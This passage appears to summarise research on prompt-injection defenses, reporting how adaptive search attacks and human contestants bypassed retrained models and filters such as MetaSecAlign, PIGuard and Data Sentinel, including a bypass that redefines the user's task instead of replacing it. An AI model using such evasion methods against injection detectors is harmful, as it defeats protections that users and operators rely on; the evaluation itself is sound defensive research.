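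(For Protect AI, the attack figures leave out some tasks that the filter made impossible for unrelated reasons.)

Retraining helped MetaSecAlign somewhat, since the search needed a median of 37 queries instead of 14. But 37 is still very few, and the improvement looked far larger against the fixed attack. Among the filters, PIGuard held up best against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A filter that blocks more attacks by also blocking legitimate content isn't necessarily better at distinguishing the two.

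Of the remaining five defenses, three add protective instructions to the prompt and two rely on a test meant to stay hidden from the attacker. One of those two, Data Sentinel, has a detector trained with a min-max objective, so its training wasn't limited to a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it in every case. Their attack redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and the detector didn't flag this as an injection. Optimizing attacks inside the retraining loop may therefore help little if the training attack searches too narrow a range of texts.

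Their search also missed attacks that people found. The search and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the contestants, because the search had one run per scenario and many people were working separately. Even so, the best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A developer who retrains only on automated attacks would leave some of these weaknesses for people to find.
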